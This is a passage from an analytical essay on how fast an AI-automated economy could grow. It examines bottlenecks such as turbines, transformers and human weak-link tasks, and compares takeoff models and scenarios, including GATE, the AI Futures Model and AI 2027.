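where g is the maximum growth rate, ρ measures how strongly people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is small, people invest a share of about 1/η. A survey of more than 200 economists, cited in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, found an average η of 1.35, which implies investing about 74% of output. But people who feared that war or some other catastrophe would destroy their investments would have a higher ρ. With g = 0.59 and ρ = 0.2, they would invest only about half, and the economy would double every 2.4 years.

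For the transition, Binder puts more weight on competition than on this formula, because nobody knows how people would save in such an economy. Two countries might start out equal, each able to grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. Few governments would be comfortable with a rival pulling ahead that quickly. The argument is weaker for companies, whose shareholders can sell their shares and spend the money.

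#### Who would buy the output

A common objection is that automation would destroy its own market. *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, a column from Senator Sanders's office, asks where demand will come from when most people cannot afford what AI produces, and warns that profits will go to fewer and fewer owners.

During the transition, companies would buy most of the additional output from one another. A robot maker orders machine tools, the toolmaker orders steel, and the steelmaker orders a power plant. None of these orders requires households to spend more. Wages might even rise at first, while factories were short of staff.

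The objection is stronger later on. Companies buy machines because they expect to sell something eventually, and they would invest less if they came to doubt it. Binder points out that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. This shows that people would want the goods, but not that they could pay for them. The buyers could instead be governments that want weapons, or owners who want larger houses and more factories. Physical production could then grow very quickly while most people gained little, so the column's concern about distribution holds even if its prediction about demand is wrong.

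### Investors instead of a planner

No real economy has a planner who knows how the next decade will go. Binder expects that in a market, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. A family that wanted a new roof would have to compete for builders with investors putting up robot factories. Markets might therefore move resources into capital goods faster than the planner, who has to protect everyone's consumption. But rising prices would be unpopular, and governments might respond by restricting exports, taxing the boom or reserving materials and electricity for households.

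Markets are worse than the planner at building things in the right order. The planner starts on power plants before the factories that will need them. A private company usually wants a customer before it builds a power plant, but that customer may not commit to a factory until it has a supply of electricity. Epoch AI's argument about staged investment in chips also applies here, because if investors wait to see what each round earns before funding the next, their delays add up.

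Siemens Energy, which makes turbines and transformers, has years of orders but does not spend its money as the planner would. Its free cash flow before tax nearly doubled to €8.8 billion in the 2026 financial year, and it announced plans to buy back up to €9 billion more of its own shares, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026), a German trade report. The planner would have spent the buyback money on factories. Shareholders can invest it elsewhere, and the company may have had trouble finding enough skilled staff and suppliers to expand faster. Still, its managers evidently did not think expanding as fast as possible was the best use of the money.

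Investors might decide differently if full automation had arrived. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. With returns like that, even cautious companies would borrow to expand, and those that did not would lose business to new competitors. Investors' behaviour in 2026 is better evidence about the first months of a transition, when many would still doubt the technology, than about its later years.

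Permits would slow the early stages too, by an amount that depends on when developers apply for them. If developers know that demand is coming, they can apply for many sites at once, and a two-year permit process delays the whole transition by at most two years. If each developer applies only after the previous project has succeeded, the two-year delay recurs with every round of projects.

### Turbines, transformers and grids

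Electricity output has to grow by an average of 19% a year to double in four years. Manufacturers of power equipment are a long way from supporting that. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that GE Vernova was taking reservations in July for delivery in 2031. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy's backlog was close to 70 gigawatts and that customers faced waits of three years or more.

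The United States uses roughly 490 gigawatts of electricity on average. If both companies sent every turbine in their backlogs to American power plants and the turbines ran 90% of the time, they would add about a third to the country's supply, or might add half if all the plants also generated power from the exhaust heat. But customers all over the world have ordered these turbines, and the last will arrive in the 2030s. Doubling American electricity with gas in four years would therefore require several times as much turbine production as the two companies have planned.

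#### Queues and production times

The third part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* bases delays on how long equipment takes to make, not on how long customers wait for it. A large power transformer, for example, takes about three months to make, but customers wait years because earlier orders are ahead of theirs.

Ignoring the queue makes sense for an economy that already has enough transformer factories, because it would have no queue, but it makes less sense for the transition. A long queue means the existing factories are full, so production can't rise much until somebody builds and equips new ones.

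Binder's transition model limits each sector to its installed capacity, but 71 sectors are too few to show this shortage. The official tables at that level group turbine makers with makers of farm and mining machinery, and transformer makers with makers of household appliances, so the planner can in effect switch a tractor plant to turbines immediately. Some of these plants could be converted, as car factories were in wartime, but turbine blades have to survive extreme heat and few companies know how to make them. The full 398 sectors would separate some of these products, but Binder found a model with that many sectors too slow to solve.

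Transformers may be as serious a constraint as turbines, because solar farms, nuclear plants and data centres all need them. Penrod reports that Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production capacity by 50% by 2030, or about 11% a year. For a rough comparison, suppose that transformers last 40 years and that the grid normally grows by 2% a year. Manufacturers would then make about 4.5% of the existing stock each year. To double the stock in four years while still replacing old units, they would have to make about 27.5% a year, roughly six times as much.

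Manufacturers are responding cautiously to the shortage. GE Vernova's chief executive said in September that the company was speeding up its additions to gas power capacity by 50% this year, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*. By November its new turbine orders were strong but had slowed, according to Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*. Slower orders give a company reason to hesitate before building a plant that will take years to pay for itself.

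#### Grid connections and Chinese solar power

Finished power plants also have to wait for a connection to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American project completed in 2023 began operating nearly five years after its developer asked for a connection. Much of that time went to studies and arguments over who should pay for new lines. AI could do the studies quickly, and a factory with its own power plant could avoid the grid altogether, so this wait should be easier to shorten than the one for turbines.

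China shows that a country can build much faster. According to its official figures, it added 277 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, raising its solar total by 45%. If the United States installed panels at that rate, and they produced a fifth of their rated output on average, they would add about 11% of American electricity use each year. At that constant pace, doubling the supply would take about nine years. Doubling it in four years would require an average pace more than twice China's in 2024, as well as batteries for the night.

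Even in China, total electricity use grew by only about 7% in 2024, a doubling time of about ten years, partly because the country did not need more. But solar power, like machinery in Binder's model, also has the advantage of starting small. It can grow by 45% a year while it is small, but that rate is much harder to sustain once it supplies most of the electricity.

Trade could help a country move faster. The model keeps net exports constant, so its planner cannot import Chinese panels or Korean transformers, as an actual American government could if relations allowed. Imports would not help the world as a whole, and every large economy would probably be trying to expand at the same time. China would start with an advantage because it already invests about 40% of its output and has much larger construction and metals industries.

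On this evidence, four years is close to the fastest that American electricity could double after full automation, and doubling that fast would require something like a wartime mobilisation. If full order books and slow construction meant that capital took an average of two years to become productive, extrapolating Binder's results linearly would give a first doubling in about nine years. Five to nine years is a more plausible range for an economy that started from 2026 conditions and relied mainly on private investment. The number of robots and the output of machinery could still grow many times over in that period, since both start small and use a modest share of the electricity.

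The starting point will also change before full automation arrives. Binder expects the economy to have shifted towards automation and capital goods by then, and the new turbine and transformer factories are an early example. If full automation comes in 2028, most of the extra transformer capacity Siemens Energy has planned for 2030 will still be unfinished. If it comes in 2040, the power industry will have had more than a decade to expand, and the first doubling could be much quicker.

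## Tasks that stay human and hold back the rest

Binder's growth rates are for an economy in which machines can do every task. Many economists instead expect machines to take over most tasks while people go on doing some tasks for decades. Those tasks would be weak links that hold back total output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this idea largely explains why economists forecast so much less growth than AI researchers do.

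### Estimating past automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a long list of tasks that either people or machines can do. A company automates a task when machines become the cheaper option. It gains almost nothing at first, because the two methods cost about the same. The gain comes later, as machines improve at the task much faster than people would have.

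No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and to estimate how much of each task machines did in different decades. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4.2% in the computer industry.

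Jones and Tonetti combine these estimates with official data on output, wages and capital to calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, the country would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then.

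ChatGPT's estimates are the least reliable part of this work, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledged in their January version. If the true automation rate is half the estimated one, machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The data would then no longer show that machines improved much faster than people.

### Why the elasticity is below one

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes every task essential. They give two reasons. First, studies of how easily companies replace workers with machines almost always find an elasticity below one, with an average of 0.3 in one review and a range of 0.4 to 0.7 in more recent estimates. Second, some of that flexibility comes from companies automating new tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates.

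Their other reason for a low elasticity is that the share of American business income going to owners of computer equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, companies would have bought so much computing power that this share rose. This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years, but AI may be able to replace more kinds of work. A lasting rise in the share during the AI building boom would count against the low elasticity.

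With a low elasticity, even unlimited output of some tasks achieves little. Suppose tasks that account for a share s of costs suddenly produce unlimited output and nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so at σ = 0.3 unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti suppose that all the work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP. Unlimited amounts of it would raise GDP by about 19%.

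### The projections and how they changed

In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti projected that faster automation would make output 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than if growth stayed constant. In March they lowered the 2060 figure to 13%. Slides for a May talk by Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show a gain of about 15%, apparently also for 2060.

They have also lowered the elasticity. They first used 0.5 in their main examples, according to extracts in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, an investment newsletter. They used 0.3 in March, and a July blog post, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), describes a version with 0.2.

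The March version also has a scenario in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, and the equations stop describing a possible economy. In the May slides, growth in this scenario reaches 13% by 2040, enough to double output in under six years. A lower elasticity alone would slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs too.

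In the scenario that continues past trends, growth looks almost the same for 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task. The projections are low largely because automation is slow. If people do 19% of tasks now and machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, the human share will take about 79 years to fall to 5%. At the computer industry's rate, it would take about 32 years. In the model, the rate starts low but rises over time.

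Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The post argues that Jones and Tonetti's own model would give similar results if it used those dates, and that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The first point is plausible, but the second is only partly right, because a shortage of lithography machines or electricity can also hold back everything else. Such a shortage need not last, though, since factories can make more machines.

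Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But he claims that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

### If one task in twenty stays human

Suppose an economy has 20 equally important tasks, with the same number of workers on each, and machines start doing unlimited amounts of 19 of them. If only the workers already on the last task keep doing it, output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)). If everyone else joins them and is equally good at it, 20 times as much of that task gets done, and output rises by another factor of 20.

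| Elasticity between tasks | Output if workers stay in place | Output if all workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 20-fold |
| 0.2 | 2.1-fold | 42-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

In reply to the weak-links argument, Binder says that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, even when no task can replace any other. He adds that by then engineers will probably have found ways to automate the last tasks. That is a guess, but the growth would fund a great deal of research on those tasks.

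Jones and Tonetti's full model also lets workers move between tasks, so the middle column of the table is not their forecast. But their total includes tasks machines already do. If people do 19% of tasks today and machines take over all but 5%, each remaining task gets 3.8 times as many workers, not 20. With unlimited machines and an elasticity of 0.3, their equations then imply that output rises about 8.5-fold. Binder's figure applies if the remaining 5% is a share of the work people do now.

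### When workers can move

The growth rate matters as much as the final total. If no task can replace another, doubling output in four years requires the number of people in the remaining jobs to grow by 19% a year. Once the economy doubles every year, the number of people in those jobs must also double every year, until the supply of displaced workers runs out. On Binder's timetable, a 20-fold expansion would take roughly a decade. That is long enough to train an electrician, but training colleges would have to expand just as fast and draw their teachers from the same scarce profession.

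Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work people may keep doing for decades: caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Many displaced workers could learn care work in months, though not all would be good at it or want to do it. Rewiring takes years of training and usually a licence. Adding people to a business deal may not help at all, since the deal depends on who trusts whom.

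Some of these barriers would weaken. An AI system that watches through a phone could guide a novice through a repair, so a lack of skill would matter less. The novice would still need a licence, and the law might still require years of supervised practice that the work no longer needed. Location would also matter, because a redundant office worker would need a visa to rewire a building in another country.

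Output can still grow considerably when most displaced workers cannot switch to the remaining work. In the 20-task example, if only a tenth of them could, the last task would have 2.9 times as many workers as before. With no substitution between tasks, output would also rise 2.9-fold. At an elasticity of 0.2, it would rise about sixfold. This is far below Binder's figure, but it would be extraordinary if it happened within a decade.

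### Research sectors that help one another

Partial automation can also lead to explosive growth in some models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026, NBER Working Paper 35155) studies an economy with several research sectors, such as AI software, computer hardware and the rest of technology. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Better chips, for example, can run more AI researchers, who then improve both software and chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further.

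Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the tendency of discoveries to get harder. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the links between sectors matter. Suppose each 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software and 0.5% in hardware, and each 1% improvement in hardware leads to a further 0.6% in hardware and 0.5% in software. In either sector alone, the improvements would shrink each round, because 0.6 is less than one. But if both improve by 1%, the next round brings a 1.1% improvement in each, the round after that brings 1.21%, and progress accelerates.

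To apply their condition to the real economy, the researchers need labour's share of income, the rate at which research gets harder in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that AI would have to take over only 13% of tasks to cause explosive growth, if it did so evenly across all sectors. Taking over 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years.

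The 13% threshold depends on an elasticity of one, which rules out weak links. At Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, unlimited output of tasks that make up 13% of costs would raise total output by only about 6%. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider bottlenecks important to the economics of AI, but reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset them. They add that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach very high growth.

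Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI cannot automate software research while other work stays human. Davidson and his coauthors instead let AI automate each kind of research separately, which fits current AI companies better. But a new chip design helps only after factories have made the chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes quickly approaches zero. Software might come close to this for a while, but chip factories would not. The six-year result is therefore more useful as evidence that the loops could be strong than as a forecast of when they would transform the economy.

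### GDP and physical output

When Binder writes that the economy could double every year, he means physical output, such as steel, electricity and machines. Jones and Tonetti project GDP, which weights each product by its price. If machines make goods much cheaper, those goods become a smaller share of GDP, while the work people still do becomes relatively expensive and makes up a larger share.

GDP could grow far less than the output of physical goods. Suppose goods account for a quarter of spending and services provided by people account for the rest. If the output of goods rose a millionfold while the services stayed the same, the formula for unlimited output implies that GDP would rise by about a third at an elasticity of 0.5, or by 13% at 0.3. A forecast of modest GDP growth could therefore be correct even if the number of machines rose a millionfold.

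Binder does not convert his results into GDP because an industrial explosion would disrupt the prices that the conversion depends on. He considers physical output a better guide than GDP to military power, employment and material abundance. GDP is more useful for judging how much better off people are, since someone who mainly wants a good nurse or teacher gains little from another washing machine.

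The measures don't account for the whole disagreement. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single kind of output, which people can consume, invest or spend on research, so in the model a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows the production of machine tools. Binder's calculation treats each industry separately, so machine-making can expand without the services that people buy. He argues that industrial growth doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

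His approach is more realistic on this point. Of the five tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list, only rewiring and negotiating have much to do with building factories, and wiring a new factory is more predictable than rewiring an old house. If all the remaining human work mattered this little to building factories, industry could grow very quickly while GDP rose much more slowly. But if people still had to repair lithography machines or master new chip processes, the shortage of human labor would limit physical output too. For forecasting an industrial explosion, it would therefore be more useful to know which industrial tasks are hardest to automate than what share of all tasks stays human.

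### Regulation and political choice

Governments can create weak links that better technology cannot remove. A law might require a person to approve building designs, supervise a power plant or sit in a lorry's cab, even when a machine could do the job better. Moving more workers into these jobs would help only if the government issued enough licences. Voters might also decide to keep people in some jobs for their own sake, or refuse to let factories and power lines cover the countryside.

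*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine objections to explosive growth and finds most unlikely to be decisive. It identifies the strength of the regulatory response as one of the main open questions and concludes that nobody should yet be highly confident of explosive growth.

Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation to build would never go away.

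This argument is persuasive for an economy that already doubles every year, where a two-year lead means four times the output, but less so for the early years. If the first doubling takes five to nine years, a country that waits two years does not fall far behind, and its government may not see the harm from waiting until much later. Other countries might be well ahead by then, but politicians often respond to visible losses rather than projected ones.

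Rivalry can also lead to more control. Binder himself mentions that the US government put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release. A government that sees AI as a source of military power may want to decide who can use it, even if that slows its own companies. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while speeding up the harms, since one successful attack on an essential system, such as finance, can damage everything that depends on it. Governments might then face pressure to restrict AI before the public has seen much extra growth.

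Countries have sometimes given up useful technologies despite competition. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while China was building more. This shows that voters don't always choose the policy that yields the most output, though the precedent may not hold for an automated economy because the gains would be far larger.

Advanced chipmaking depends heavily on ASML and TSMC, which Binder also overlooks in claiming that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. While this dependence lasts, a few governments could prevent most other countries from starting an industrial explosion. Their control would weaken if robots could run on older chips or if another country learned to build chipmaking equipment itself. An agreement to limit automation would therefore be easiest to enforce before automated factories spread, but at that point governments would have the least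 evidence that they needed one.

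## How takeoff models and scenarios combine the two speeds

Two forecasters can agree about chips, robots and human bottlenecks and still publish very different dates, because few takeoff models include all three. One model may fix the chip supply, another may extrapolate it from past trends, and a third may calculate it from investment. Some leave out the years it takes to build fabs and factories, or treat physical work such as laying bricks the same as cognitive work such as writing reports. The results also cover different outcomes, since some models give a date for automated AI research and others give a path for GDP, while scenarios describe robots and factories.

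### Davidson's 2023 model

Many later forecasts build on Davidson's 2023 model. It starts with an estimate, based on comparisons with the human brain, of the computation needed to train AI that could do any mental task. As chips and better algorithms increase effective compute, AI takes over more tasks in software and hardware research, which makes effective compute grow faster. In the model, takeoff is the period between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. The AI Futures Project describes the method in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

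Suppose takeoff requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years without any help from AI. Takeoff gets shorter as AI does more of the research.

Better chip designs also raise effective compute, but only after a delay of about a year. In a takeoff shorter than that, AI's work on chip design would come too late to help, so the gains would have to come from software. A year is reasonable for a new design that an existing production line can make, but much too short for building a new fab. Davidson's milestones concern mental tasks, so his model can estimate when AI could do any desk job, but not when a robot economy would arrive.

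With Davidson's original settings, the model's forecast for such AI was 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the same model with newer data gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The new data moved the forecast about a decade earlier without any change to how the model represents hardware.

### GATE, a model of the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) goes further and calculates investment and output as well. Ege Erdil, who later debated takeoff with Kokotajlo, was its first author. The model works in a cycle:

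1. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption, AI and other capital.
2. The AI money pays for chips, fabs and data centres, and for research into better chips and algorithms. Together these determine effective compute.
3. The compute used for training determines what share of tasks AI can do. The compute used to run AI determines how many digital workers are available for those tasks.
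4. People, digital workers and other capital produce more output, which the planner divides again.

The planner maximizes people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. Users can add a resource in fixed supply, such as land, and choose what happens to displaced workers. At one extreme, these workers all move smoothly to the remaining human tasks, and at the other, they leave the workforce permanently.

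The model represents physical delays as adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand compute or other capital quickly. In a common version, these costs rise with the square of the growth rate, so the disruption from expanding a factory by 40% in a year costs four times as much as the disruption from expanding it by 20%.

A planner who faces only an adjustment cost, and no lead time, will pay it and expand if the returns are high enough. ASML's customers in 2026 did not have that option. Adjustment costs represent overtime, rushed construction and premiums to suppliers well, but they are a poor way to represent a two-year wait for equipment that nobody has started to build, unless the modeller makes very rapid expansion almost infinitely expensive.

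This difference helps explain why the planner invests so much. In one GATE result, the optimal AI investment is about $25 trillion, more than 20 times the capital spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. The model's documentation gives reasons not to read such a figure as a forecast. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task, whereas real investors would hold back because they are unsure. The planner also counts benefits that no single company could collect, such as research that helps its competitors. Epoch AI built optional additions to address both problems, and each reduces investment.

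GATE's treatment of physical work is a bigger problem for predicting when an industrial explosion would happen. The model puts all tasks on one scale and automates them as effective compute grows. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model does not distinguish manual tasks from mental ones. A digital worker in GATE can therefore take over a welder's job as soon as there is enough compute, without waiting for anyone to build a robot. GATE also leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI, but that omission would make its projected growth too slow rather than too fast.

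With median settings, GATE predicts AI that can do almost everything in 2034, six years before Erdil's own median for full automation.

### Two models of AI research

#### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025. It covers the automation of AI software research in three stages:

- In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons and adjusts for changes in compute, staff and the help that AI gives to researchers.
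- In the second, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher and can replace the whole research staff.
- In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, and eventually the limits of what is possible.

The third stage depends mainly on whether better research taste can sustain acceleration by itself. The project measures this with b, the time AI takes to double its effect on the speed of research divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take a little over three months when b is 0.7 and 26 months when b is 1.2. In the median case b is 1.2, so research taste alone does not produce an explosion. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*.

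These figures for b leave out new chips, which the full model includes. New chips matter most when b is above one, because a company whose software gains are slowing has to rely more on hardware. Some simulated takeoffs last months. In others, the explosion stops early, and AI reaches superintelligence only after companies get more compute.

But the model takes that compute as an input, using the project's projection of the leading company's chips. In the projection, growth slows as investment, power and chip production approach their limits, and faster AI progress does not change this. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that it leaves out automated hardware research, automated hardware production and the automation of the wider economy.

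Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, corrects for this by judgement. With his settings, the model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of fully automated coding. He raises that to 60%, largely because automated hardware and industry could provide more compute if software progress stalled. He thinks a year might be long enough for this automation to make a substantial difference. That is optimistic for chip production, given the wait for EUV machines, but reasonable for new chip designs. It is also reasonable to expect a substantial difference within three years.

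Compute also affects when takeoff begins. With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicts a superhuman coder about five years later than the old one did. About one of those years comes from including the compute needed for experiments, and another from projecting slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of AI research was 2031, a year later than the model's, but by November 2026 it had moved to 2027.

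#### METR's simpler version

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one of them, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa built a version with eight, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its main equation is

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

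S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so at f = 0.99 each person's work goes 100 times as far. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. The share f rises with effective compute, C × S. The increase in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation is very uncertain, ranging from 4.5 to 67 times.

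At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. If compute and software stay the same, automating 99% of tasks then makes research only about 2.6 times as fast as with no automation. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which by itself raises research output about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, compute growth raises research output as much in a year and a half as automating 99% of tasks does.

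The results of a model that takes the chip supply as given thus depend heavily on the supply it assumes. Kwa assumes that compute still doubles in 2030 and that its growth then slows gradually, so compute grows about 28-fold in five years. If AI chips had by then taken over most advanced production lines, and wafer capacity and chip designs kept improving at their late-2026 pace, the industry's compute would grow only about ninefold in the same period. A leading company could increase its compute faster than the industry by taking chips from its competitors, but not indefinitely.

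A shortage after 2030 would have a limited effect on Kwa's median date for 99% automation, because that date is already 2032. It would have more effect on what happens afterwards, which he does not try to forecast. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or governments slow it down. His example of a stall includes growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030 while companies find no new ways to improve AI.

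METR's note acknowledges that neither of the two models tracks how AI changes the wider economy, or how those changes feed back into AI. Neither model represents factories, robots or power plants, so their dates for superhuman research are compatible with an industrial explosion the following year or several decades later.

### How *AI 2027* reaches a robot economy

*AI 2027* describes physical industry, but in a story rather than a calculation. AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, takes over all AI research in August and reaches superintelligence in December. A shortage of chips already limits progress at this stage. In September, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million people. But algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast, because the company is short of compute for experiments.

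The scenario's supply of new chips comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a separate projection that examines bottlenecks in the supply chain. In the scenario, the US government also has a plan to take data centres from other companies, which would raise the leading company's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. That would increase its compute 2.5-fold, about as much as a year of growth at the recent pace, without any new chips. In a takeoff that lasts only months, moving existing hardware can matter more than manufacturing more of it.

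The physical economy begins to change in 2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones, suspend most regulations there and let AI plan production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers build factories while the AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, much as in the first stage of *The Industrial Explosion*. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. Their economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the ordinary economy makes it grow faster.

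#### The evidence for the robot economy

*AI 2027* supports this speed with three comparisons. In the Second World War, countries quickly converted car factories to make planes and tanks. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Plants and insects can double their numbers in weeks, which suggests that very advanced machines might do so.

The wartime comparison is the most relevant because it involves real factories changing products under pressure, but it does not support the robot figure, at least if the robots are humanoids. Output would have to grow more than ninefold a year to go from the late-2026 rate of about 64,000 humanoids a year to 12 million by the end of 2028, compared with about 4.5-fold a year for American tanks during the war. Making 12 million a year would also require about 24 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, at the density Denain and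 Rivière assume for robot factories, and the scenario allows roughly six months to build or convert them.

*AI 2027* describes "a variety of robots", however, and manufacturers already make almost three million wheeled robots a month, mostly vacuum cleaners. Meeting the forecast would be easy with simple machines but very hard with robots that can replace construction workers. *AI 2027* predicts that superintelligence will design robots that are both better and cheaper to make, which would help, but a new design also needs new tools and suppliers.

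The time a car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars is weak evidence of how fast an automated economy could double, because it leaves out the industries that supply the factory. Binder's calculation includes those industries and still gives a doubling time of about a year for a mature automated economy, so the figure in *AI 2027* is plausible even though its argument for it is weak.

The early years are harder to defend. If the automated sector loses little to wear, the simple transition model's formula for the time it takes to catch up with the ordinary economy becomes ln(1 + 1/s)/g, where g is the sector's own growth rate and s is the share of ordinary output it receives as new capital. With a doubling time of one year and s at 13%, catching up takes 3.1 years. A robot economy that started in mid-2028 would therefore catch up in the second half of 2031, even without construction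 delays.

In the scenario, robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. This requires the doubling time to fall well below a year almost immediately. Of the three comparisons, only the biological one, which is the weakest, supports such speeds.

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he still expected roughly the same sequence of events, perhaps delayed by a year or two. This was his intuition, and the model he had just helped publish could not be used to test the industrial part of that sequence.

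### *AI 2040* and controlled growth

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Lifland, Kokotajlo, Dean, Greenblatt and others, July 2026) describes a future that the group recommends rather than predicts. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

Under the agreement, governments try to slow the improvement of algorithms while companies keep building data centres, so AI progress comes mostly from hardware, the reverse of the usual pattern. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips. One commenter preferred that governments restrict compute instead, which would also slow algorithms, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. The choice matters because if the agreement collapsed after years of building, the world would have an enormous stock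 of chips, and a single advance in algorithms could take effect on all of them at once.

Physical growth is still extremely fast in this scenario. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report GDP growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33. Countries then limit growth to one doubling a year by trading compute permits, and AI stays at about the level of the best human experts for a time in the mid-2030s. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a dividend paid to every citizen replaces wages.

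Growth of 85% a year is a continuous rate of about 0.62, slightly above the 0.59 that Binder estimates for an economy that reinvests all its output and builds quickly. To grow that fast while also paying a generous dividend, an economy would need considerably better production methods than today's. The date would also be hard to meet, because Binder's transition model approaches such growth only about four years after full automation. Reaching it by 2032–33 would require machines that can do nearly everything by 2028 or 2029, unless much of the GDP growth came from AI services that need few factories.

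#### Objections from industry

Readers of the project's work have questioned whether industry could move nearly this fast. One, who had spent much time in industrial plants, argued that people in research laboratories underestimate ordinary factory problems. Folding sheet metal, for example, sounds basic but is very hard for a machine to learn, and many such tasks need a specialist. The reader expected an industrial robotics company founded today to take until about 2040 to mature, and pointed out that SpaceX was founded before Facebook but took far longer to get close to going public.

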